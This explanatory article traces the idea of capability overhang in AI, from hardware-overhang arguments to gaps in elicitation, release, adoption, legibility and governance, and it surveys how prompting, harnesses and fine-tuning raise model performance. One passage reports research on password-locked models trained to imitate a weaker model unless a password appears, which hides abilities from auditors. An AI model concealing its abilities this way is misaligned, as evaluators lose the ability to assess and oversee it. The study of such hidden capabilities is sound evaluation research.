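# Capability Overhang in AI, and Whether Institutions Can Keep AI Systems Legible

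## What capability overhang means and where the idea came from

Capability overhang is a general term for the gap between what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and what people have discovered, used, understood or regulated. Writers on AI took the word "overhang" from an older debate about computer hardware and have since applied it to several different gaps. The idea matters for work and government because an existing ability can have effects without further invention. A company may find that software it already pays for can do a job it was about to hire for. A regulator may learn of a dangerous use a year after the public got the tool. Both cases depend partly on legibility, the degree to which an institution can know what a system can do, what it is doing and why, well enough to act on it.

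### Basic terms

Most of these systems are large language models. A model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Developers set the parameters by training. In pre-training, the first stage, a computer predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions and works through problems. Fine-tuning is a lighter form of this further training, often on a narrow set of examples.

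Developers choose a model's data, size and training method but don't specify its abilities directly, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) warned that brief interactions with a model are often misleading and that experts could not yet interpret its inner workings.

What a finished model can do also depends on how people run it. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and a model allowed to generate thousands of tokens of reasoning often solves problems that it fails when it has to answer immediately. A harness is the software around the model that provides memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Frontier models are the most capable models of their day,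 though the label is loose. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, notes that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably.

### Hardware overhang

The older idea grew out of an argument about the price of computing. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) gives the argument in three steps. First, Moore's law, the long rise in computing power per dollar, will lead to cheap processors of human-level power by, say, 2040. Second, these processors will lead to human-level AI within another 30 years. Third, human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had both made similar arguments.

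Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would happen if the software for human-level AI arrived after the hardware. They concluded that an early intelligence explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. The longer the software takes, the more hardware is available to run it. If researchers find the software while a human-level system still needs the largest computer in the world, only one such system can run until a second computer of that size is built. If they find it decades later, when the same computing power costs a thousandth as much, thousands of copies could be running within weeks.

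An overhang can also appear before chips get cheaper. The Alignment Forum's *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry that cites a 2012 essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The argument for expecting this starts with the human brain, which forecasters had often used to estimate how much computing AI would need. LessWrong's *Computing overhang*, a version of the entry on a related site, points out that ancestral selection pressures shaped the brain, while human designers can take a completely different route. If the brain's methods are far from the most efficient, those estimates are too high, and the necessary hardware may already be in place.

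The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhang in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) when he wrote about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A large stock of hardware that could be converted to run AI was one reason to think the passage could be quick. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Many more systems would then soon follow the first powerful one. In the alternative AI Impacts describes, the software comes first, the first powerful AI is very expensive, and powerful AI stays rare.

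All of these writers had in mind software that did not yet exist. The question became more immediate in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, used "overhang" to describe a case where people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but have not done so "because no-one's realised it's possible". On this view, the chips and the basic method were available, but the executives who could pay for them had not noticed.

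Jones's case was mostly arithmetic. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent, very roughly, $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Scaling the model up a hundredfold for $1 billion would take about 1% of that, and Jones expected GPT-3 to set off such projects within months. The post also went through what might get in the way:

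- The scaling trend that OpenAI had published was due to break down long before the money ran out.
- A model a thousand times larger would want about 10 trillion tokens of training text.
- Linking 500,000 processors is a different engineering problem from linking 500.
- GPT-3 alone accounted for chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply.

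The predicted timeline of months proved too short, at least for OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023, but the predicted direction was right. Two years after the post, a commenter on it reported that DeepMind and Google Brain, which had both doubted that scale alone would do much, had moved "enormously towards scaling".

Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, complained that neither "compute overhang" nor "hardware overhang" had an agreed definition and that researchers were using several. When Stein-Perlman asked some friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which Stein-Perlman thought was a useless concept. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so a claim about hardware means nothing until the speaker says how good the methods are. Stein-Perlman thought the best candidate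 for a standard meaning was that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up, but preferred that people avoid the term or define it each time.

The replies supported the point. One commenter listed seven things the term had been used to express, including the chance that a small group far from the frontier makes a breakthrough, the prospects for controlling AI by controlling chips, and the difference between the computing needed to build an AI system and to run it. Another defended the concept, arguing that it is worth asking whether researchers are one or two easy insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) at a fraction of today's cost. This commenter proposed two overhangs, one before AGI and one after it. The first concerns whether a new algorithm could deliver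 AGI before training runs reach their largest feasible size. The second concerns how much more intelligence the first AGI could get out of the same computing by improving its own algorithms. The commenter argued that shorter timelines imply a smaller second overhang, but had to correct the definition of that overhang twice in the thread. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) examines another use of the term, in the policy argument that a pause in AI development would let unused hardware build up.

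### Abilities that nobody has found

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, applied the word to the models themselves. The first trace is in *Import AI 305*, an October 2022 issue of his weekly newsletter, where Clark (2022) listed "capabilities versus safety overhangs" among the inspirations for a short story without explaining the phrase. Seven weeks later, in *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) explained the idea fully under the line "Houston, we have a Capability Overhang problem". This appears to be the earliest developed use, though someone may have used the phrase before.

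Clark was responding to a list of 137 "emergent" abilities that the researcher Jason Wei had gathered from several models. An ability is emergent in this sense if small models are very bad at it and models past some size are much better. The list included arithmetic, word unscrambling and college medicine. Clark reasoned that people knew of these abilities only because someone had built a benchmark and run models on it, and that there were presumably others nobody had thought to test. He concluded that models were "far more capable than we think", and called the techniques for exploring them "very juvenile".

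Emergence alone does not establish this. An ability that appears at a certain size and is promptly detected by a benchmark was never hidden. The argument also needs the premise that tests cover only a small part of what a model can do, and a list of the abilities that tests found cannot show how many they missed. Clark did have a technical reason to expect surprises. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), an Anthropic paper that he co-wrote, had noted that developers can forecast a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from "scaling laws" that relate error to size, data and computing. They cannot forecast in the same way which skills will come with a given loss.

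OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 provides better evidence. Dario Amodei, who worked on the model and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled at a conference that the company had found abilities it did not anticipate, such as speaking Italian and writing Python code. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build JavaScript websites. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* reports Amodei's remark that some abilities come to light only once a developer has put the model in front of a million people. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, also came well after GPT-3. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model scored 17.9% with ordinary prompting and 58.1% with chain of thought. The parameters were the same in both runs,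 so the model already had most or all of the ability before anyone discovered the prompting method.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Clark wrote that it had a capability overhang "like GPT-3 before it", in a passage that Willison (2023) reposted. He added that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do, and therefore the full range of plausible misuses was also unknown.

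Clark's later examples involve more work by the user. In *Import AI 397* (January 2025), he described an experiment in which researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small, unmodified general-purpose model, pairs of promising protein sequences and prompted it to propose new ones by mutating or combining them. It did significantly better than a standard evolutionary search on several tasks. In another case, the research organisation FutureHouse added software around the same model, which then matched the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on difficult bioscience tasks. Clark concluded that even if all AI progress stopped, people would keep discovering meaningful scientific uses for existing models.

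The same issue covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had turned existing models into capable reasoners by fine-tuning them on 800,000 worked samples. This case is harder to classify because fine-tuning changes the parameters, and at some point the developer is adding an ability rather than uncovering one. Anyone estimating the size of an overhang has to decide how much extra training, software and computing to allow.

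### Abilities that few people use

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) gave the term another meaning, defining capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do now and the value that most people, firms and countries actually get from them at scale. Much of this gap involves known abilities that some users already use. OpenAI's main evidence is a comparison between its heaviest users and typical ones.

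OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a longer paper from the same month, compared AI to steam engines and semiconductors. It argued that the biggest economic gains from such technologies came from putting new capabilities into widespread everyday use, and that the overhang grows when innovation outpaces adoption. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo treated the problem as one of product design, writing that raw intelligence would not be enough and that the company had to "turn that capability into usefulness".

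The remedies depend on the definition. OpenAI proposed publishing data on how people use AI and which jobs are growing or shrinking, widening access to its tools and to computing power, and making the tools easier to adapt. Clark had called for a better science of evaluation to show what models could do and what harm might result. Neither approach solves the problem the other addresses. A hospital that has not trained its staff to use an AI tool gains little when specialists discover another ability in it. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, adding users gives more people access to that ability without helping anyone understand it.

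People do discover some capabilities just by using a model, as Amodei's remark about a million people implies, and OpenAI likewise wrote that finding new uses takes a community of people exploring the tools. But users mostly publicise what is useful or amusing. Someone who finds a way to commit fraud with a model has good reason to keep quiet, so wide use is a poor substitute for studying harmful capabilities.

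The two gaps can move in opposite directions. When researchers publish a new way to get better answers from an existing model, less of its ability remains unknown, so Clark's gap shrinks. But OpenAI's gap, between what the model is known to be able to do and what most people get out of it, grows and stays large until people change how they work. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its definition, since wider access and heavier use bring it revenue. The gap may still be real, but describing it as value not yet captured assumes that more use is better.

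Loosely defined terms cause practical problems once they enter law. LawAI counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and warned of "governance misspecification", which happens when a law relies on a term that is, or becomes, a poor proxy for what legislators care about. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. A statute that required an agency to reduce the capability overhang would have a worse problem, because the agency's task would depend on whose definition it used. Under Clark's definition it should pay for testing, while under OpenAI's it should help people use the tools more, whether or not testing is finished.

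## The different gaps the term covers, and the argument built on them

On 21 January 2026 OpenAI published two different definitions of capability overhang. Its paper on ending the overhang defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), an article by the head of the company's programme for governments, defined it as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Osborne's gap would close if all users caught up with today's heaviest ones, but the paper's gap might remain large, because even heavy users may miss much of what the tools can do. In April, the Global Governance Institute's commentary *The Capability Overhang* (2026) applied the term to businesses, schools and regulators alike.

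### Five gaps

These comparisons are easier to tell apart if each has its own name. One name includes the term "elicitation", which means using prompting, tools, more computation or light further training to get a model to show an ability it has.

| Gap | What it compares | For whom | Cost to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | What a model can do with good elicitation, against what tests have shown | Anyone who relies on the tests | Money, computation and expert time spent on elicitation |
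| Release gap | A developer's best internal model, against the best model available to the public | People without access to the internal model | Price per task, with the same harness for both models |
| Adoption gap | What released AI tools can usefully do, against what people and organisations do with them | A particular user, firm or country | Price of the tool, plus training and changes to the work |
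| Legibility gap | What deployed systems do, against what the responsible institution understands | That institution | Staff time and access needed to find out |
| Governance gap | The uses and risks that exist, against those that enforceable rules cover | People in a given jurisdiction | Compliance and inspection |

The elicitation gap means little unless the resources available to close it are stated. METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, aims to measure the abilities likely to be accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer's own test result is only a lower bound, because an outsider with a better harness or more computing power may get further. But a model that has memorised the test answers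 will score above its real ability.

The release gap can change without any change to the models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive about three weeks later, on 30 June. Unless a rival was selling an equally good model, the public's release gap grew and then shrank again.

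The difficult word in the definition of the adoption gap is "usefully", which means useful for the adopter's own purposes after all costs. OpenAI's comparison of heavy and typical users does not measure this directly. In a footnote to its paper, OpenAI calls the comparison an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the most the tools can do.

A legibility gap is specific to an institution. If the developer's engineers know that a tool misreads handwritten forms but the hospital that bought it does not, the hospital has the gap. To close it, the hospital would need to know enough to correct the tool or explain a decision to a patient.

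Only rules that someone can enforce help close the governance gap. Under the European Union's AI Act, the obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, so the gap stayed open for that year. Riegler and colleagues identify another problem with the same law. It assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, but none of these roles clearly fits a party that builds a harness around someone else's model.

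### What counts as a capability

The elicitation, release and adoption gaps all depend on what a model "can do", and researchers do not agree on what that means. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found no established definition of "capability". In practice, researchers collect tasks that seem to need an ability and check whether the model can do them, so the result depends heavily on which tasks they pick. Partly for this reason, different teams have reached opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs.

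Anwar and colleagues describe three ways to be more exact:

- A capability can be a match between the model and a target function over a stated set of inputs. A model might have the capability of addition over whole numbers but not over decimals.
- It can be a computation inside the network. A model would then have the capability of addition if any part of it can add, even if that part is rarely active.
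- It can be a statistical factor that explains why some models do better than others across many tests, much as psychologists infer general abilities from people's scores. The factors may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as an ability.

Whether a model has a capability can depend on whether it is judged by its outputs or by its internal computation. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse every question about toxic chemicals. The model lacks the capability if judged by its outputs on those questions, but it may have it if judged by its internal computation.

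Newer papers don't share a definition of capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, so a single failure shows very little. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) instead estimates eight underlying capabilities for each system, with a margin of uncertainty for each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That account works well for the model that refuses chemistry questions, but it requires a definition of trying that applies to machines.

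It is also unclear whether a capability belongs to the model or to the system built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that existing definitions of "AI model" differ on what kind of thing a model is. Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a small program and set a pipeline built around a 1.2-billion-parameter model to find them. The pipeline found all nine. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, including pattern-matching rules and a stock of prepared attack inputs, the model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for two. They had tuned the pipeline on these same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. But the difference between the two runs shows that almost all of the ability came from the hand-made parts.

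*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions that are informal but easier to apply. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself, so asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from a party if the model possesses it and that party does not know a prompt that brings it out.

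It is therefore hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since the right prompt may be hard to find. An ability can also be hidden from one party but not another. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The ability is in the model's parameters either way, but an auditor without the password would miss it.

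### Hard cases

Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of question only with $100,000 of computation per answer. The elicitation gap includes this ability only if the budget is at least that large. A drug company choosing which compound to take into trials might find the price low, while a clerk with a $4,000 insurance claim would have no use for the ability. People replying to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about such cases. One excluded enormous spending on inference because it is so inefficient. Another guessed that spending as much as human wages, or far more, might deliver the abilities of models six to 12 months away, though at a cost that would make them somewhat impractical. The right budget for a commercial forecast is what customers would pay, and for a security assessment it is what a hostile government would pay.

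Definitions differ on whether to count an ability that appears only after light fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possession excludes it, because the definition covers only prompts. METR includes it, since a thief, an employee or anyone with an openly published model could do the fine-tuning. So it makes sense to count the ability for people who can alter the parameters, but not for those who can only send prompts.

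As with the models that DeepSeek fine-tuned, it may also be unclear whether the training uncovered the ability or created it. Prompts can raise the same doubt. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add and that learns to multiply from a prompt explaining the whole procedure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much information the model absorbs in training. They record the model's error on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the error that the finished model makes on new examples, and add up the differences:

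Excess description length = (sum of errors on *n* training examples at first sight) − *n* × (average error of the final model on new examples)

Errors are measured in bits, and an error is larger when the model gave the right answer a lower probability. Suppose two models both start with an error of 5 bits per answer and end at 1 bit. The total for each model is the sum of its errors above that final 1 bit. The first model makes an error of 5 bits on each of two examples and then reaches 1 bit, so its total is 4 + 4 = 8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 2 bits, so its total is about 2,000 bits. The two models had the same error before training, but the low total suggests that the first already had the ability. A low total suggests this only when the error also falls a lot, because a model trained on random labels also has a total near zero,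 even though it learns nothing that carries over to new examples.

*Bits That Count* reports that, in several families of real models, eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap under study. Neither result gives a natural cut-off between eliciting and teaching.

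If a model succeeds once in fifty tries, its usefulness depends on how easily someone can recognise the success. With independent attempts, 50 tries produce at least one success 64% of the time, and 150 tries do so 95% of the time. That is good enough for an attacker, who can easily tell whether a break-in worked, but nearly useless to a doctor who would have to check 49 wrong diagnoses to find the right one. Long tasks are harder still. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that small errors compound over many steps and make people less willing to deploy a system. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only 36% of the time.

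The tester should also look at why the attempts failed. METR separates "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, from real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. If a bug spoiled 40 of the 49 failed attempts, the model's success rate is closer to one in ten. METR describes these categories as informed guesses, not confirmed by experiment. It also warns that an occasional success on a very hard task may be a lucky guess.

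A company may use a translation tool every day even though nobody there can explain how it works. The company has no adoption gap, but whether it has a legibility gap depends on what it needs to know about the tool. Translations that read well may be enough for the canteen menu, but for contracts the company needs to know which kinds of clause the tool gets wrong.

People also reject some uses of AI on purpose. A court may decide that a judge must write every sentencing decision, however well a model could do it. Counting this as an adoption gap would treat a deliberate choice as a failure to keep up. A reasonable test is whether the court would still refuse if it knew exactly what the model could do and switching took no money or effort. If so, the use is outside the adoption gap. The model could still do the work, however, and a later government could quickly reverse the decision.

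### An insurer installs a claims agent

A hypothetical insurer handles 200,000 home and motor claims a year. It buys a claims agent, which is a language model in a harness, to read files, request documents from customers and decide what to pay.

The insurer first tests the agent on 1,000 closed claims, and it matches the senior adjusters' decisions on 620. A contractor then spends $40,000 on a better harness, and the agent matches them on 810, using $2 of computation per claim. At that budget, the original test had an elicitation gap of 19 percentage points. The model's developer also has an unreleased model that would match the adjusters on 900 claims in the same harness. That makes the release gap 9 points, but the insurer cannot measure it.

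The agent could handle 120,000 simple claims a year at least as well as the staff and at lower cost. The insurer decides that people should handle the 20,000 that involve an injury, which leaves 100,000 for the agent. The agent actually handles 30,000, so the adoption gap is 70,000 claims.

The insurer's audit team counts a decision as understood if it can say what evidence the agent relied on and when the agent tends to go wrong. The team can do this for 24,000 of the 30,000 decisions, so the legibility gap is 6,000 decisions. National law requires insurers to give reasons for refusing a claim, and a regulator can fine them if they don't. The governance gap is the 3,000 offers the agent makes each year to settle for less than the full amount, which no rule covers.

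Management now extends the agent to all 100,000 claims, so the adoption gap falls to zero. But the new work includes storm, theft and water damage, and the agent fails in different ways on each. The same audit team can account for only 40,000 decisions. The legibility gap grows from 6,000 decisions to 60,000, or from 20% of the agent's work to 60%. If the share of reduced offers stays the same, the governance gap grows from 3,000 to 10,000.

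Some things are as easy to measure after the expansion as before. A random sample of 1,000 decisions estimates an overall error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether the agent handles 30,000 claims or 100,000. But if 500 of the 100,000 claims involve an unusual type of roof, the sample will contain only about five of them, too few to show whether the agent treats those owners badly. The insurer could also spend part of its savings on more auditors to keep the legibility gap from growing. Closing an adoption gap widens a legibility gap only when use of the agent grows faster than the work of understanding it.

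### The overhang argument

The worry behind much writing on capability overhang is that what happens at this insurer could happen across an economy. As an argument it has four premises:

1. AI models hold much ability that nobody has shown or that few people use.
2. Institutions come to understand AI systems more slowly than the systems' capability grows.
3. People and organisations can take up unused ability quickly.
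4. Rules and safety nets adapt more slowly than people take up the ability.

The conclusion is that shocks arrive faster than institutions can absorb them. A shock here is a change in jobs, prices, security or public services that is large and sudden enough to need a response.

Parts of the argument appear in an earlier post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, which argues that companies race to build new models before they understand the current ones. A safety rule that takes effect only when tests detect a dangerous ability may therefore come much too late. Premises 3 and 4 add claims about employment and how fast organisations change, which the post covers less.

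The conclusion depends on timing. Suppose all the insurers in a country could expand their claims agents within nine months, while the regulator needs six months to notice unfair settlement offers and another 24 to bring in a rule. If both processes start at the same time, the agents would be in full-scale use for 21 months before the rule protected customers. The argument needs premise 2 because a regulator that already understood the agents could have started on the rule before the expansion.

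Premises 1 and 3 are in some tension. A well-known ability that has gone unused for years supports premise 1, but it also suggests that something is slowing adoption, which counts against premise 3. An ability hidden from everyone avoids this problem, because people might take it up as soon as someone finds it. A known but unused ability also gives institutions time to prepare. The argument is therefore stronger if the same ability is both large and quick to take up than if the evidence for size comes from slow adoption and the evidence for speed comes from newly discovered prompts.

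Premise 1 would look doubtful if skilled, well-funded teams kept finding little that ordinary tests had missed. A good check, suggested by one commenter on the LessWrong post, is whether the best models from six, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. If they fall far short, most progress has come from new ability. A short search would not settle the matter, and neither would one with a poor method. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have in numerous cases elicited latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and notes that fine-tuning might need more examples than testers have. The part of the premise about release would be weakened if internal models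 were barely better than public ones, and the part about adoption if heavy users produced no more of value than light users.

Premise 2 compares two speeds, so evidence from a single date is not enough to test it. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, describes the science of capability evaluation as underdeveloped, which is a claim about its present state. A shrinking delay between a model gaining an ability and the responsible institution describing it correctly would be evidence against the premise. Fewer surprises after release would also count, if people were looking just as hard.

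Slow change inside organisations would count against premise 3, even where the tools are cheap and well known. The Global Governance Institute cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and says organisations took fifteen years to catch up with the technology. It expects AI to move faster. A defender of the premise needs cases in which whole industries, not just enthusiastic individuals, changed their work within months.

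Rules or safety nets that took effect before most of the harm would be evidence against premise 4. Existing law might do this without a new statute, if courts hold a company liable for its AI agent's decisions as they would for an employee's. Unemployment insurance that expands automatically when jobs disappear would also count. Governments can sometimes act within weeks, as the June 2026 export-control directive showed, but a quick measure counts against the premise only if it protects the people the shock would hurt.

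## How much ability testing and non-release hide

The most direct way to test whether AI models have much ability that nobody has shown is to run a model differently, without changing its parameters, and measure how much its score changes. In published experiments, the change has ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 30 points, depending on the task and on what the model had to work with at the start.

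### How a finished model gains ability

Suppose an accountant pastes 40 invoices into a prompt and asks for the total without any working. The model has to produce the figure within a few tokens and will often get it wrong. The easiest remedy is a better prompt. The model does better if the accountant tells it to copy out each amount and keep a running total. It bases each new token on all the text so far, including its own, so it can use each subtotal in the next step, and the longer answer gives it more computation.

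Tools help with things the model does badly. When the model writes a line of code that adds up the amounts, the harness runs the code and puts the result into the model's next input. The model now has to use code at the right times, but it no longer has to be good at adding. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and 40 long invoices may not fit. A better harness can open them one at a time and keep the amounts in a file. It can also pass back error messages so that the model can fix its own code.

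With more inference compute, the model can add everything up again and look into any difference between the totals. The accountant can also run it ten times and take the most common total, but this works less well when the attempts all disagree and nobody can check them.

A software supplier could also fine-tune the model on a few thousand correctly handled batches, so that it would do all this without special instructions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counts such training as elicitation if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and as creation if it expands what the model can reach. On this view, fine-tuning on examples can do either, and so can reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

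### The compute-equivalent gain

These improvements appear on different tests and in different units, so they are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute *C′* to reach the same score, then:

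Compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. A new harness raises the score to 47%. To gain those seven points with the old harness, the developer would have had to train with about five times the compute (10^0.7). This estimate depends heavily on how much the score rises with training compute. If each tenfold increase added only 2 points, the same seven-point gain would require more than 3,000 times the compute (10^3.5).

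Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements of the day into tools, prompting, scaffolding (harnesses), methods of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Some of their estimates were:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
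| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent harness that searches among possible solutions | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

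Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so fine-tuning it at that rate would cost under $500,000. Far more groups could afford to extend a frontier model's abilities than to train one.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single figure. Many of the figures are minimums because of the method used to estimate them. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a set of tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain from the tools at more than 20, although the two models also differed in other ways. The gains are also specific to particular tasks. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT,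 a version that follows instructions, produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. The survey also did not establish how gains combine when developers use several enhancements together, so two gains of 5 do not necessarily produce a gain of 25.

Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through problems at length, came later and helped with a wider range of tasks. Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) put its gain at roughly 10 on mathematics and science tests, with individual estimates for Anthropic's models running from 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The estimate involves some guesswork about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. It also combines the effect of the training with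 the effect of longer answers, since reasoning models write much more. In Anthropic's models, the two seemed to contribute about equally.

These figures show that developers repeatedly found large improvements in models they had already trained. But they may find less to improve in a model that already has reasoning training and a good set of tools.

### Harnesses for newer models

In coding, giving a model tools matters far more than what developers build on top of them. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested models on machine-learning competitions set for people. In one version, the model wrote a complete program and saw the error message if it crashed. In the other, it could open files, run code and fix mistakes as it went. With six hours in each version, strong models did much better in the second, and weaker models improved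 too.

The researchers also tried four ways of searching among solutions, helper agents, and three agents working in parallel, but none of these made a significant difference. When they encouraged the agent to delegate, the share of tasks on which it would have won a medal fell from 56% to 45%, though the margins of error overlapped. They then compared their single agent with four elaborate published harnesses, none of which beat it with any frontier model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one harness scored higher on average, but within the margin of error. The researchers think that training models to use tools has replaced the work that harness designers used to do by hand.

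Elicitation seems to affect pass rates less than it once did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an older forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62% with thorough elicitation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared harnesses on newer models and found that pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, with only the largest difference distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. On a fixed budget, a harness that wastes tokens can hide an ability just as much as one that lowers the pass rate.

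Harnesses still matter when the model is short of a resource such as context. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a coding agent with a context window limited to about 20,000 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

The evidence for a large remaining gap comes mostly from broader tasks. Starace tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but among Anthropic's models the strongest gained the most on these questions.

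That 28-point difference leaves out runs affected by a software fault. With those runs counted as failures, it was 14 points. The basic harness also had different tools from the other two. Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably made a harness with a separate planning step more useful than usual. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

Some of the reported differences are also due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that led consistently across seven models. It also noted that many comparisons rest on single runs, which can't show how much a score varies when the same test is repeated.

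### What more inference compute buys

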